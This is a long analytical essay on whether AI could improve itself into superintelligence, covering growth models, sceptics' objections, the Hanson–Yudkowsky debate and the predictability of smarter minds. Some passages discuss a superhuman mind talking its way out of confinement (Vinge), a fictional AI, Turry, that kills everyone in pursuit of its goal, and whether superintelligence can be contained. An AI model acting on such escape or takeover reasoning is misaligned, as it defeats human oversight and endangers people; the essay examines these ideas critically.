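If the company buys no more hardware, *C* stays fixed, and dividing by *A* gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each gain in efficiency adds automated staff, which raises the growth rate through λ, but also uses up easy ideas, which lowers it through β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* is above 1.

Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, his *r* is 1.2, while the ratio λ/β is 1.5. Both measures cross 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but their values aren't directly comparable.

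The table works through three invented cases. In each, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| β | *r* = λ/β | Ord's exponent | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | about 35 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.9 months | 21 months | about 121 months |

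Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. Depending on β, that takes three years (top row) or ten (bottom row), yet the length of the second doubling differs by less than two months between those rows. In the top row, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into about 46 months, when the equation reaches a singularity. Chan and colleagues add up doubling times in the same way, using published estimates that put *r* above 1, and find that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

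A weaker form of Aschenbrenner's forecast can hold even if *r* is below 1. Suppose automation immediately raises progress from half an order of magnitude a year to five. With β at 0.6, the pace stays constant and a decade of progress takes one year. With β at 0.8, the pace falls from the start, but the same progress still takes just under four years, by which time the pace has returned to its old level. A large enough initial speedup can therefore produce a lot of progress even if the loop can't sustain itself. Aschenbrenner made this point too, but he thought the loop would sustain itself, because efficiency had risen about a hundredfold in four years while research effort at a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. That would put *r* at about 2, but compute for experiments also grew in those years and must have contributed something.

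### Full automation is not enough

The step from *A* to *L* assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to efficiency. This assumption fits best when efficiency refers to the cost of running AI, since halving that cost doubles the number of copies. Cheaper training yields better researchers instead of more of them, but Chan and colleagues assume the same proportionality there, which they describe as potentially questionable.

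*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats that link as something to measure. It expresses each link in the loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, and multiplies the elasticities together. In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, suppose that 1% more efficiency yields only 0.5% more effective labour. The loop then contributes 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, less than the 0.4 lost to harder ideas, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Good overlooked this possibility when he wrote "unquestionably".

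Cunningham and colleagues call growth that passes this test "self-sustaining acceleration". They reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, a much stricter meaning than usual. They also expect the elasticities to change as research proceeds, so a loop could pass the test for a while and then fail it.

The loop of AI speeding up AI research can span several companies and include people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adapts the reproduction number from the study of epidemics to compare how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly research gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements lead to larger improvements in later rounds. Human reviewers can remain part of the process, as long as useful results still reach the next model.

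In one of Burtsev's extensions, companies learn from each other. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to a further improvement 0.8 times as large at the same company and another 0.3 times as large at its rival. Neither company could keep the process going alone, but together they can, because the total, 1.1, is more than 1. This fits the gradual view well, since AI research as a whole could keep accelerating even though no single project could. Someone who tested each company separately could therefore miss the acceleration.

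### Improvement comes in cycles

In the growth equation, every small gain immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a model before using it for research. Ord argues that this delay changes what kinds of growth are possible.

In the top row of the table, gains can feed back only once every three months. Efficiency rises by 32% in the first cycle and by a larger percentage in each one after that, more than doubling in the fifteenth. By month 45, AI is about 820 times as efficient as at the start. The smooth version of the equation reaches infinity about a month later. The version with cycles reaches about 1,800 times the starting efficiency at month 48, and it never reaches infinity, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to an infinite amount.

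Ord proves that whenever improvement comes in cycles, a mathematical singularity occurs only if capability grows without limit as the cycles go on and the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time. For example, cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit.

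Bigger improvements can't produce a singularity if the cycles don't shorten fast enough. With cycle lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, an AI could improve by an ever larger factor each time and still never reach one. If each cycle took half as long as the last, gaining a fixed amount each time would be enough. Cycle length therefore matters more to a singularity than the size of each improvement, although most earlier models leave it out.

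In Solomonoff's series, chip speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on. The series satisfies both conditions and reaches infinite speed at four years. If no new generation of chips can take less than three months, the first four doublings still finish on schedule at month 45, but the fifth takes three months instead of six weeks. At four years, the chips are 32 times as fast as they were at the start. They then double in speed every three months, and after six years they are about 8,000 times as fast as they were at the start.

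In this example, each cycle brings exactly one doubling, so growth is faster than exponential while the cycles are shrinking and exponential once they reach their minimum length. Growth can stay faster than exponential even with cycles of constant length, if the percentage gain rises each time. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, then 30%. After ten months, it would be 67 times its starting value, compared with 2.6 times at a steady 10%. This pattern never produces a singularity, although under some economic models such accelerating growth would be a sign that one is coming.

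Kurzweil had a different reason to doubt that a mathematical singularity would happen. Ord notes that Kurzweil found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". Kurzweil preferred an equation in which growth is proportional to *A* times its logarithm. This gives doubly exponential growth, which is extremely fast but remains finite at every date, even without any delay in the loop.

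### How short the cycles could get

Training a leading model can take three months or more, so it is an obvious process to speed up. According to Ord, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 work considered AI systems that keep making the training of their successors faster. If the first cycle took three months and each later one were 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many cycles would fit into 30 months. Eth and Davidson don't claim that such improvements could continue forever. Once training time reached some minimum, shortening it could no longer lead to a singularity, though perhaps there would already have been a period of very fast growth.

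A company could also give up some efficiency for speed. Aschenbrenner suggests using one of his five orders of magnitude to shorten training, which would turn a three-month run into one of about nine days. But he thinks a company would more likely do only one or a few large runs during the year, each combining many discoveries from smaller tests. The research would then speed up fairly smoothly while the finished models improved in big jumps. Christiano's argument is less reassuring in that case, because people outside the company might never use the intermediate versions.

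An AI can rewrite its scaffolding, the ordinary software around the model, much faster than a company can train a new model. Ord expects such loops of self-improvement to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. At the other extreme, he estimates that designing a successor to the present method of printing advanced chips takes decades. He thinks AI could shorten many of these loops considerably, but that each probably has a minimum length.

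Burtsev finds a similar limit from the delay alone. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and improvements take six months to produce better research tools, the effect of a small extra improvement can't double faster than about every ten months, however much effort the laboratory adds. Cutting the delay to three months would halve that minimum doubling time. Burtsev also finds that a loop only just above the threshold may look like ordinary progress for a while, so an observer could easily miss the start of an acceleration.

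Ord thinks it is plausible that progress would go through four phases. Human researchers would first produce steady exponential progress. As AI took over the research, cycles would shorten and growth would become faster than exponential. Growth would then settle into a new exponential at machine speed, and finally level off as AI approached some limit. The growth equation might describe the second phase well and still be badly wrong about how it ends. A measured *r* above 1 is therefore evidence for acceleration within the measured range, but much weaker evidence about what happens beyond it.

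Even without a singularity, progress could be too fast for people to keep up with. Ord points out that AI could make the existing trend run ten times as fast without changing its shape. A decade of progress would then happen every year, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

### More workers or better minds

In the usual form of the growth equation, *A* is the amount of AI work that a given amount of compute can do. If *A* rises a thousandfold, a company can run a thousand times as many automated researchers, but none of them needs to be more intelligent than before. Ord therefore calls the process a "labour explosion" and says that an actual intelligence explosion still has to be modelled. In Bostrom's terms, the equation describes growth in the number of AIs, and perhaps in their speed, but not in their quality.

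Ord treats the result as a rough lower bound because the automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more than making it cheaper. Chan and colleagues suggest that one brilliant researcher may be able to do what no number of mediocre ones can. If so, gains in intelligence would speed up research by more than the equation implies.

The lower bound applies to AI research, but the growth claim is about almost everything. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI might quickly get better at making training code more efficient, and so speed up its own development, while improving much more slowly at other work. Chalmers had earlier asked which abilities would rise along with the ability to design machines, and left the question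 open.

One reason to expect such a gap is that much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Ord doubts that present methods could master work that is hard to score cleanly, even with unlimited compute. He argues that efficiency could rise without limit and the AI might still be no better than a person at some of that work.

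## The case that progress would slow down or stay moderate

Sceptics about an intelligence explosion make three claims that people often confuse. The first is that AI won't speed up its own development at all. The second is that it will, but that progress will level off before AI is far more capable than people. The third is that progress will speed up at many companies at once, so no single system will become far more capable than the rest.

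Only an early levelling-off of progress directly contradicts the claim that slightly superhuman AI would soon become vastly superhuman. If many companies speed up together, the result is many vastly superhuman systems. Even without acceleration, progress could still be fast. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, which would make it a thousand times higher in under four years. Someone who rejects the claim because they expect no acceleration must therefore also argue that this pace will fall, or that gains in efficiency bring much smaller gains in ability.

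### Whether there is any acceleration

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that no AI system has shown sustained self-improvement. He writes that in experiments designed to produce it, gains levelled off after a cycle or two. He adds that people devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025.

El Louadi's two charts are weaker evidence than they look. The first shows smooth progress from 2012 to 2025 with no upward bend, but he calculated that line from the growth in training compute and a standard formula for how compute improves a model, so it would look the same whatever AI was contributing to research. The second compares rising research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but they have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100%. Good would also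 have expected no explosion so far, since his argument starts only once machines design AI better than people do.

More recently, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied research at the AI company Anthropic. It found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Dean Ball, who works at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI but says he writes only for himself, discussed this finding in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in November 2026.

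Ball distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. As far as Ball knows, no technology has done this, and even people don't design their children's brains to be better than their own.

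He considers METR's study good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion, because he suspects that human researchers usually define the well-specified tasks, following goals that managers set. He also questions how much of the speedup comes from AI being a better researcher. METR was confident that larger training runs didn't explain it, but companies also use compute to run models that write code, design experiments and generate training data. The leading companies have expanded that compute enormously since the period METR used as its baseline.

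The distinction matters a lot for who controls AI development, which is Ball's main concern, but less for speed. Ball thinks weak recursion could raise AI capabilities faster over the next year or so than ever before, and in Burtsev's model a loop that includes human reviewers can still sustain itself. Ball's more important argument against an explosion is that capital limits weak recursion. If every round of improvement requires a bigger hardware purchase, the companies' ability to pay will limit progress before long.

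### Why fast growth might not last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, though many sceptics deny both. He objects only to the claim that self-improving AI will then become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and controls humanity's future.

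At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Even with a doubling every two years, it takes twenty. Bostrom's book includes a much faster model, in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

Thorstad warns against projecting any such curve forwards. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth has since stopped accelerating, and a 2019 United Nations projection has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

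Thorstad concludes that the prediction of an explosion is an extraordinary claim, meaning it starts out improbable and needs strong evidence. His 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". The milder "undersupported" suits his argument better, because most of the paper shows that the case for an explosion is incomplete, not that an explosion won't happen.

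Some of Thorstad's critics deny that accelerating growth is extraordinary. A commenter on *Summary*, Nicholas Kruus's forum digest of the paper, pointed to research suggesting that the world economy has followed a hyperbolic curve over the very long run. If so, more acceleration would only continue the pattern. In the discussion of Riley Harris's *Summary* of the same paper, a defender of Thorstad answered that the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential, and that history's shifts from slower to faster growth are different from sustained growth faster than exponential.

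This dispute about economic history doesn't settle much about AI, because it can't show whether software research will run short of good ideas after a tenfold improvement or a millionfold one. Thorstad is right that believers need evidence about the whole distance, and a few years of rapid progress are evidence only about the first part of it. How much this weakens their case depends on how far AI has to go. Another commenter on Kruus's digest asked why growth had to be sustained, when a few days of explosive growth might be enough to leave people behind. The reply was that a short burst would be like population growth between 1800 and 2000, impressive but not a break in history. That fits Thorstad's definition, although a burst that took AI from slightly to far above human level would confirm the growth claim even if growth then stopped.

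### Harder ideas and slow steps

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry had to spend vastly more on research to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. AI researchers might learn faster and remember more than people do, but they would still face the harder discoveries that remain.

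The growth equation in the previous section already includes diminishing returns as β, so they don't rule out acceleration on their own. Under Moore's law, a doubling every two years made chips about three million times better between 1971 and 2014, while achieving a doubling became eighteen times harder over the same period. If chips had designed their own successors, with effort proportional to the number of transistors, effort would have grown far faster than difficulty. In reality human engineers did most of the work, so the industry had to keep hiring. It is an open question whether an automated AI workforce would grow faster than the problems get harder, and researchers have tried to estimate this for software. In the discussion of Harris's summary, Thorstad's defender agreed that diminishing returns aren't decisive.

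One slow step can also hold up a whole process. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, points out that speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm makes it at most ten times faster, as with the 100-day project in the previous section. He says a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his example supports only the weaker conclusion that a bottleneck limits the speed of progress. Research that ran ten times faster would match the pace Aschenbrenner forecast, and could continue at that pace until the ideas ran out.

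Researchers can also sometimes work around a shortage. A critic in the discussion of Harris's summary pointed out that a company short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use compute to generate more. A shortage of chip factories is harder to work around because they take years to build.

In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg listed seven things that might limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself: economic growth, investment, experiments, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. The AI researchers Loosemore and Ben Goertzel answered them in turn in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They assume a machine that can already do the work of an AI researcher, and they define an explosion as a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level. They say that even a century-long climb would be "an explosion of sorts", so part of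 their disagreement with sceptics is over what counts as an explosion.

They thought money would be no obstacle, because governments and companies would rush to fund a machine that could understand its own design. This answer has held up well, since investors have invested heavily in AI without waiting for such a machine.

On software complexity, they replied that an AI that found its own code too difficult to improve could leave it alone and move to faster hardware. But hardware was also on Sandberg's list, so this only shifts the problem. They accepted that if the first such AI needed a supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds of supercomputers quickly but not a million within a couple of years. They expected this to slow only the early stages, since the first copies would help design cheaper machines.

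They worried less about bandwidth and the speed of light. Because neurons are slow, a machine with a brain-like design could run perhaps a thousand times faster on electronic components before communication became the limit. Present language models don't offer this gain, because they have run on fast chips from the start.

Loosemore and Goertzel were least sure whether experiments would limit progress, since some can't be hurried. But they argued that laboratories complain about the cost and shortage of good researchers, not about slow experiments, and that it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of talent and experimental speed at the same time. This is a good reason to think that more researchers would help now, but it is much weaker evidence about a world with a thousand times as many, where experiments would be the obvious bottleneck. They conceded part of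 this by assuming that physical experiments wouldn't get in the way when they described a thousand years of science arriving in one year.

Physics also limits hardware more directly. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more densely produces dangerous heat, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. These are serious obstacles to better chips, but better algorithms can improve AI on existing ones. Hilton observes in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that in the very long run, computing resources can grow no faster than the cube of time, because that is how fast a civilisation could spread through three-dimensional space. Limits this remote mean that acceleration has to end eventually, but they wouldn't keep AI anywhere near the human level.

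### Whether more computing power brings more intelligence

Thorstad's fifth argument is that performance has risen much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power rose exponentially, but performance rose only linearly. The number of transistors on a leading chip also rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks what that could mean.

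Whether growth looks exponential or linear depends partly on the scale. In chess's Elo ratings, a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred times as much. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore increasing that ratio exponentially against a fixed opponent. Neither scale is the true measure of chess intelligence, and Chalmers ran into the same difficulty with his 10% gains.

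Thorstad invited believers to offer a measure that does grow exponentially, and said nobody had supplied a plausible one. METR's time horizon is now a candidate. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that an AI can complete half the time. Thomas Kwa, a main author of that work, says in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that it rose about sixfold in nine months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a doubling time of roughly three and a half months for 2025, about the same rate. Kwa warns that the estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and by more for recent models. He adds that a time horizon isn't the length of time an AI can work independently.

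The exponential growth of the time horizon partly answers Thorstad. But training compute, spending and research staff grew over the same period, so the trend doesn't show that performance rises in proportion to computing power. It also doesn't show that an AI with a time horizon six times longer is six times better at designing AI, and Thorstad asked for an argument of that kind too.

Thorstad's objection applies less to the economic models, which measure how much research AI can do rather than how intelligent it is. But that means they describe only what Ord called a labour explosion, and Thorstad's doubt still applies to whether such an explosion would lead to minds of much higher quality.

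### The evidence from Turing and from Moore's law

Thorstad also argues that the best-known defenders of an intelligence explosion gave little evidence for the growth their argument requires. Chalmers's main evidence for his proportionality thesis was the contrast between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that a single case from the beginning of computing can't show that returns stay high through many generations of machines.

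He also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing, yet they didn't design a computer. The example also fails when restated in terms of design skill alone. Turing's machines may have had no ability to design anything, and his achievement could equally be evidence that his own ability was far above average. If so, a large difference in the designer produced a large difference in the design, as one would expect. These criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis without much support, though they don't show that it is false.

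Bostrom gave five reasons for expecting AI to remain easy to improve. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but modest: researchers could improve a brain emulation once they had one, train AI on a larger library, or run it on more hardware. He says any of these might help for a while, but humanity already has the Library of Congress, and its help has been limited. The other two reasons are that a single software insight could produce superintelligence, and that an AI's general reasoning could become good enough for it to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad thinks these merely restate the hypothesis they are meant to support.

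Bostrom's model that reaches infinity in 18 months assumes that computer systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant design effort. Each doubling adds more capacity than the one before, so constant effort produced larger and larger gains, which means that recalcitrance, in his formula, was falling. He then added an AI whose design effort grows with its intelligence, and the two effects together give a curve that goes to infinity.

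Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant, since semiconductor research needed eighteen times as much in 2014 as in 1971, and that capacity isn't the same as intelligence. The first objection is weaker than he suggests, because Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of improvement, not per doubling. If chips became three million times better while effort rose eighteenfold, the effort behind each extra unit of capacity fell more than 100,000-fold. The second objection is much stronger. If intelligence rises by one fixed step whenever capacity doubles, each step took eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, so recalcitrance rose. Bostrom's model needs an account of how intelligence scales with hardware, which Moore's law doesn't provide.

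### Many small insights and many competitors

The economist Robin Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very fast, but he doubted that one project could do this alone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this, starting in 2008. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which develops a set of tools that improve one another. It keeps the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

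The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If anyone was in a position to pull far ahead of competitors, he was. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought Engelbart fell short because effective tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

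He also said that a winner's lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when rivals can copy each other or share technical standards. He believed farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier transitions mostly because information leaked more easily.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Engelbart's tools didn't improve his team's brains, whereas an AI could improve the system that does the designing. Yudkowsky also expected each AI's improvements to stay with that AI, because AI systems of the time differed so much in design that one could hardly use another's discoveries.

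*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective, compared the two men's predictions with what had happened since and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. Most AI systems now use neural networks, very often a type called the transformer, so an improvement for one purpose is often useful for others. Developers can sometimes combine two related networks by averaging their weights. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter much more than compute, and had guessed that a mind of human ability could run on a 2008 desktop computer, but progress in the following years depended heavily on more compute.

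Hanson was less accurate about how machines would acquire knowledge. He thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world into a database by hand, and Yudkowsky correctly dismissed it. Hanson was right that a capable system needs to know a great deal, but language models learn most of it through one general training method, without anyone assembling it piece by piece. The need for so much knowledge is therefore a weaker obstacle to rapid progress than it seemed in 2008. The need for compute and the ease of copying still make a single winner less likely.

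*Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* records a live debate between the two. Hanson concluded afterward that one AI team was quite unlikely to find a new design that would take it from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks. A commenter replied that a lead doesn't have to be that sudden, because the United States tested a nuclear weapon four years before the Soviet Union did, and four years could be a very long time in an intelligence explosion.

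If AI ability doubles every five years, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival has AI that is about 7% more capable. If ability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes its AI 64 times as capable. So the faster AI improves, the faster discoveries have to spread to keep competitors close together. Companies can also slow this spread by publishing less.

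## Whether a person can predict a mind smarter than any human

Vinge first met this problem as a science fiction writer, when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the attempt, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. An author can easily say that a character is brilliant, but has to think of every brilliant thing the character does. Authors can imitate a mind that is merely faster by taking more time, as when a fictional detective solves in ten seconds a murder that the author spent three months devising. But they can't write down an idea they could never have, however long they take.

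People who want to predict a smarter mind may be asking about four different things. A club player watching a strong chess program can try to predict its next move or who will win. After a surprising move, she can try to understand the reasons for it. She can also ask what the program's goal is, which is obvious in chess but may not be for an AI that acts in the wider world.

Vinge thought people couldn't foresee even the general outcome. Urban agreed, and added that they couldn't understand the machine's reasons afterwards. But he thought they would know its goals because they would have programmed them. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) claims only that people can't predict a smarter AI's exact actions. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks that people who know a smarter agent's goals can often predict the outcome with great confidence. He doubts that they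 would know the goals of an AI built with present methods.

### Vinge's wall and Urban's chimpanzee

Vinge said in 1993 that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now it seemed close. When he asked himself what would happen a month or two after superhuman intelligence arrived, he could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind.

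He expected the result to be strange because he thought strongly superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves, expand or shrink a self to suit the problem, and communicate much faster than speech allows. He thought even good and evil might not apply in their usual form, because he believed those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds.

Vinge still made predictions. To argue that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up, he asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. He was sure that, over some years of their own time, they could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He didn't know what the advice would be, but he was confident of the result because he assumed the prisoner would want to escape. But his prisoner is only a very fast human, who is easier to predict than the minds he thought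 mattered most.

Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen both objected to Vinge's view, in replies that Yampolskiy quotes. Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics still exclude some futures. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing superintelligences to behave in some ways as economics predicts. He also suggested listing the values that a superintelligence's most influential creators were likely to hold, and treating each as a forecast of how the world would end up. These predictions are very broad, and the last one assumes that the creators manage to pass on their values. But they are predictions about outcomes, so if even one is reasonable, people can predict something about a future with superintelligence.

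In the second part of *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Urban says that a chimpanzee can get used to seeing a skyscraper but can never understand that people built it. He thinks people would be equally unable to understand a "slightly superintelligent" machine. He says a machine near the top of his intelligence scale could spend years trying to teach people the simplest part of what it knows, with no more success than a person teaching ants.

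The comparison may exaggerate how helpless people would be. Chimpanzees have no language in which someone could explain an architect's drawing to them, whereas people have writing and mathematics, and can check an argument line by line even when it is far too long to hold in mind. People would get something from a long explanation, although they might check every line of a proof without seeing why it works. Aschenbrenner made a milder comparison in *Situational Awareness*, expecting superintelligence to be roughly as far ahead of adults as adults are of elementary-school pupils. A seven-year-old can't follow calculus, but can understand why nobody should drink bleach, and can often tell what an adult wants. How much people would understand depends almost entirely on the size of the gap, and neither author has evidence for the size he chose.

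Urban also says "there is no way to know what ASI will do" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Yet later in the same essay, in a passage that Wait But Why's *Artificial Intelligence Revolution* reproduces, he predicts what one would do in great detail. A fictional company builds a machine called Turry to practise handwriting a short message to customers, and gives it the goal of writing and testing as many notes as it can. Turry becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and covers the Earth with neat stacks of notes.

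Urban could tell this story because he assumed that a machine's goal is whatever its makers programmed, and that greater intelligence wouldn't change it. Turry's makers could not have foreseen how it would kill them, but anyone who took its goal literally could have predicted the notes. The story is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Urban's own remarks about chimpanzees.

### A proof that exact prediction is impossible

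Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its goals, even if they know the goals. His proof is by contradiction, so it starts by assuming the opposite:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
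3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the assumption in step 1 is false.

The argument works fairly well if step 1 means predicting every decision, in every situation, without help. Someone who could do that could act exactly as the superintelligence would, and it is hard to see how they would be less intelligent. But this proves only that a less intelligent person will fail to predict some decisions, not that they will fail to predict any particular decision, or even most.

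A player can predict most of a champion's moves and still be weaker than the champion. Suppose she guesses 90% of the moves correctly. If her guesses are independent, she has about a 1.5% chance of predicting all the champion's moves in a 40-move game. If she played the moves she guessed, she would differ from the champion about four times a game, and a few bad moves are enough to lose to a strong opponent.

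People can also predict a decision without being able to work it out for themselves. If the world champion is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. Someone who saw a chess program's reply to a position yesterday can predict its reply today, as long as the program has no random element and nobody has changed it. A person can also run a copy of the program and see what it does.

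If the person runs a copy of the superintelligence, step 3 no longer follows from step 2. The person can make the same decisions, but only by consulting a machine as smart as the superintelligence. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, avoids this problem by limiting the claim to predictions that people make without a machine's help.

A reader of that entry objected that a person could still work through a chess program with pencil and paper. This is true in principle, but the person would be too slow to predict a move during a game. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who examined one a second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its calculation.

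Running a copy on a computer is practical but has limits too. The copy needs the same inputs as the original, which is easy to arrange in chess but much harder for a system that reads the news or talks to strangers. The person sees what the copy did but doesn't necessarily learn why. If the copy's actions could do harm, it also has to be run in a setting where they can't.

Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to forecast better than chance. He proposes measuring unpredictability by how much an observer's beliefs change after seeing what the system does, and estimates that it is roughly proportional to the gap in intelligence between observer and system. He goes well beyond his proof when he concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. A person who can't predict a chess program's next move can still be certain that it won't move a bishop like a knight,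 because the software allows only legal moves. It may be impossible to set such limits on a system that acts in the world, but showing that would take a separate argument.

One such argument uses a theorem by the logician Henry Gordon Rice, which Yampolskiy also cites. Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a procedure could decide whether any given program would ever do something unsafe. Someone could take any harmless program, add an unsafe instruction at the end, and apply the procedure. The combined program would reach that instruction only if the original one stops, so the procedure would also decide whether the original stops. Since no procedure can do that for every program, none can check every program for safety.

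*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that engineers need to check only particular programs, not every possible one, and that a program that prints one sentence and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER also warns that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice, and that this could be a great source of risk. So the impossibility of checking every program doesn't rule out predicting a superintelligence, though it gives no reason to think that doing so would be easy.

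### Why the winner is easier to predict than the moves

Chess ratings show how someone can be nearly certain of a result and still have little idea how it will come about. In the Elo system, a player's expected score against an opponent rated *D* points higher is

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Suppose a club player rated 1,500 faces a champion rated 2,800. The difference is 1,300, and 10^(1300/400) is about 1,778, so her expected score is 1/1,779, or about 0.06%. She should score roughly one point in every 1,800 games. Players this far apart rarely meet, so the exact figure is uncertain, but she can be extremely confident that she will lose. She still can't reliably name the champion's next move.

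In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky wasn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so he would have predicted the same move for either player in any given position. His belief that Kasparov was the better player affected only his prediction of who would win.

This is puzzling, because the moves determine the result. Suppose the club player writes down how likely she thinks each of the champion's moves is in every position, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. In any one position, she expects the same moves from the computer as from the champion. But she has a much better chance of beating the computer, because it will sometimes make the bad moves she wrongly thought the champion might make. If the champion plays a move she thought unlikely, she suspects it is better than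 it looks, whereas the same move from the computer is probably a blunder.

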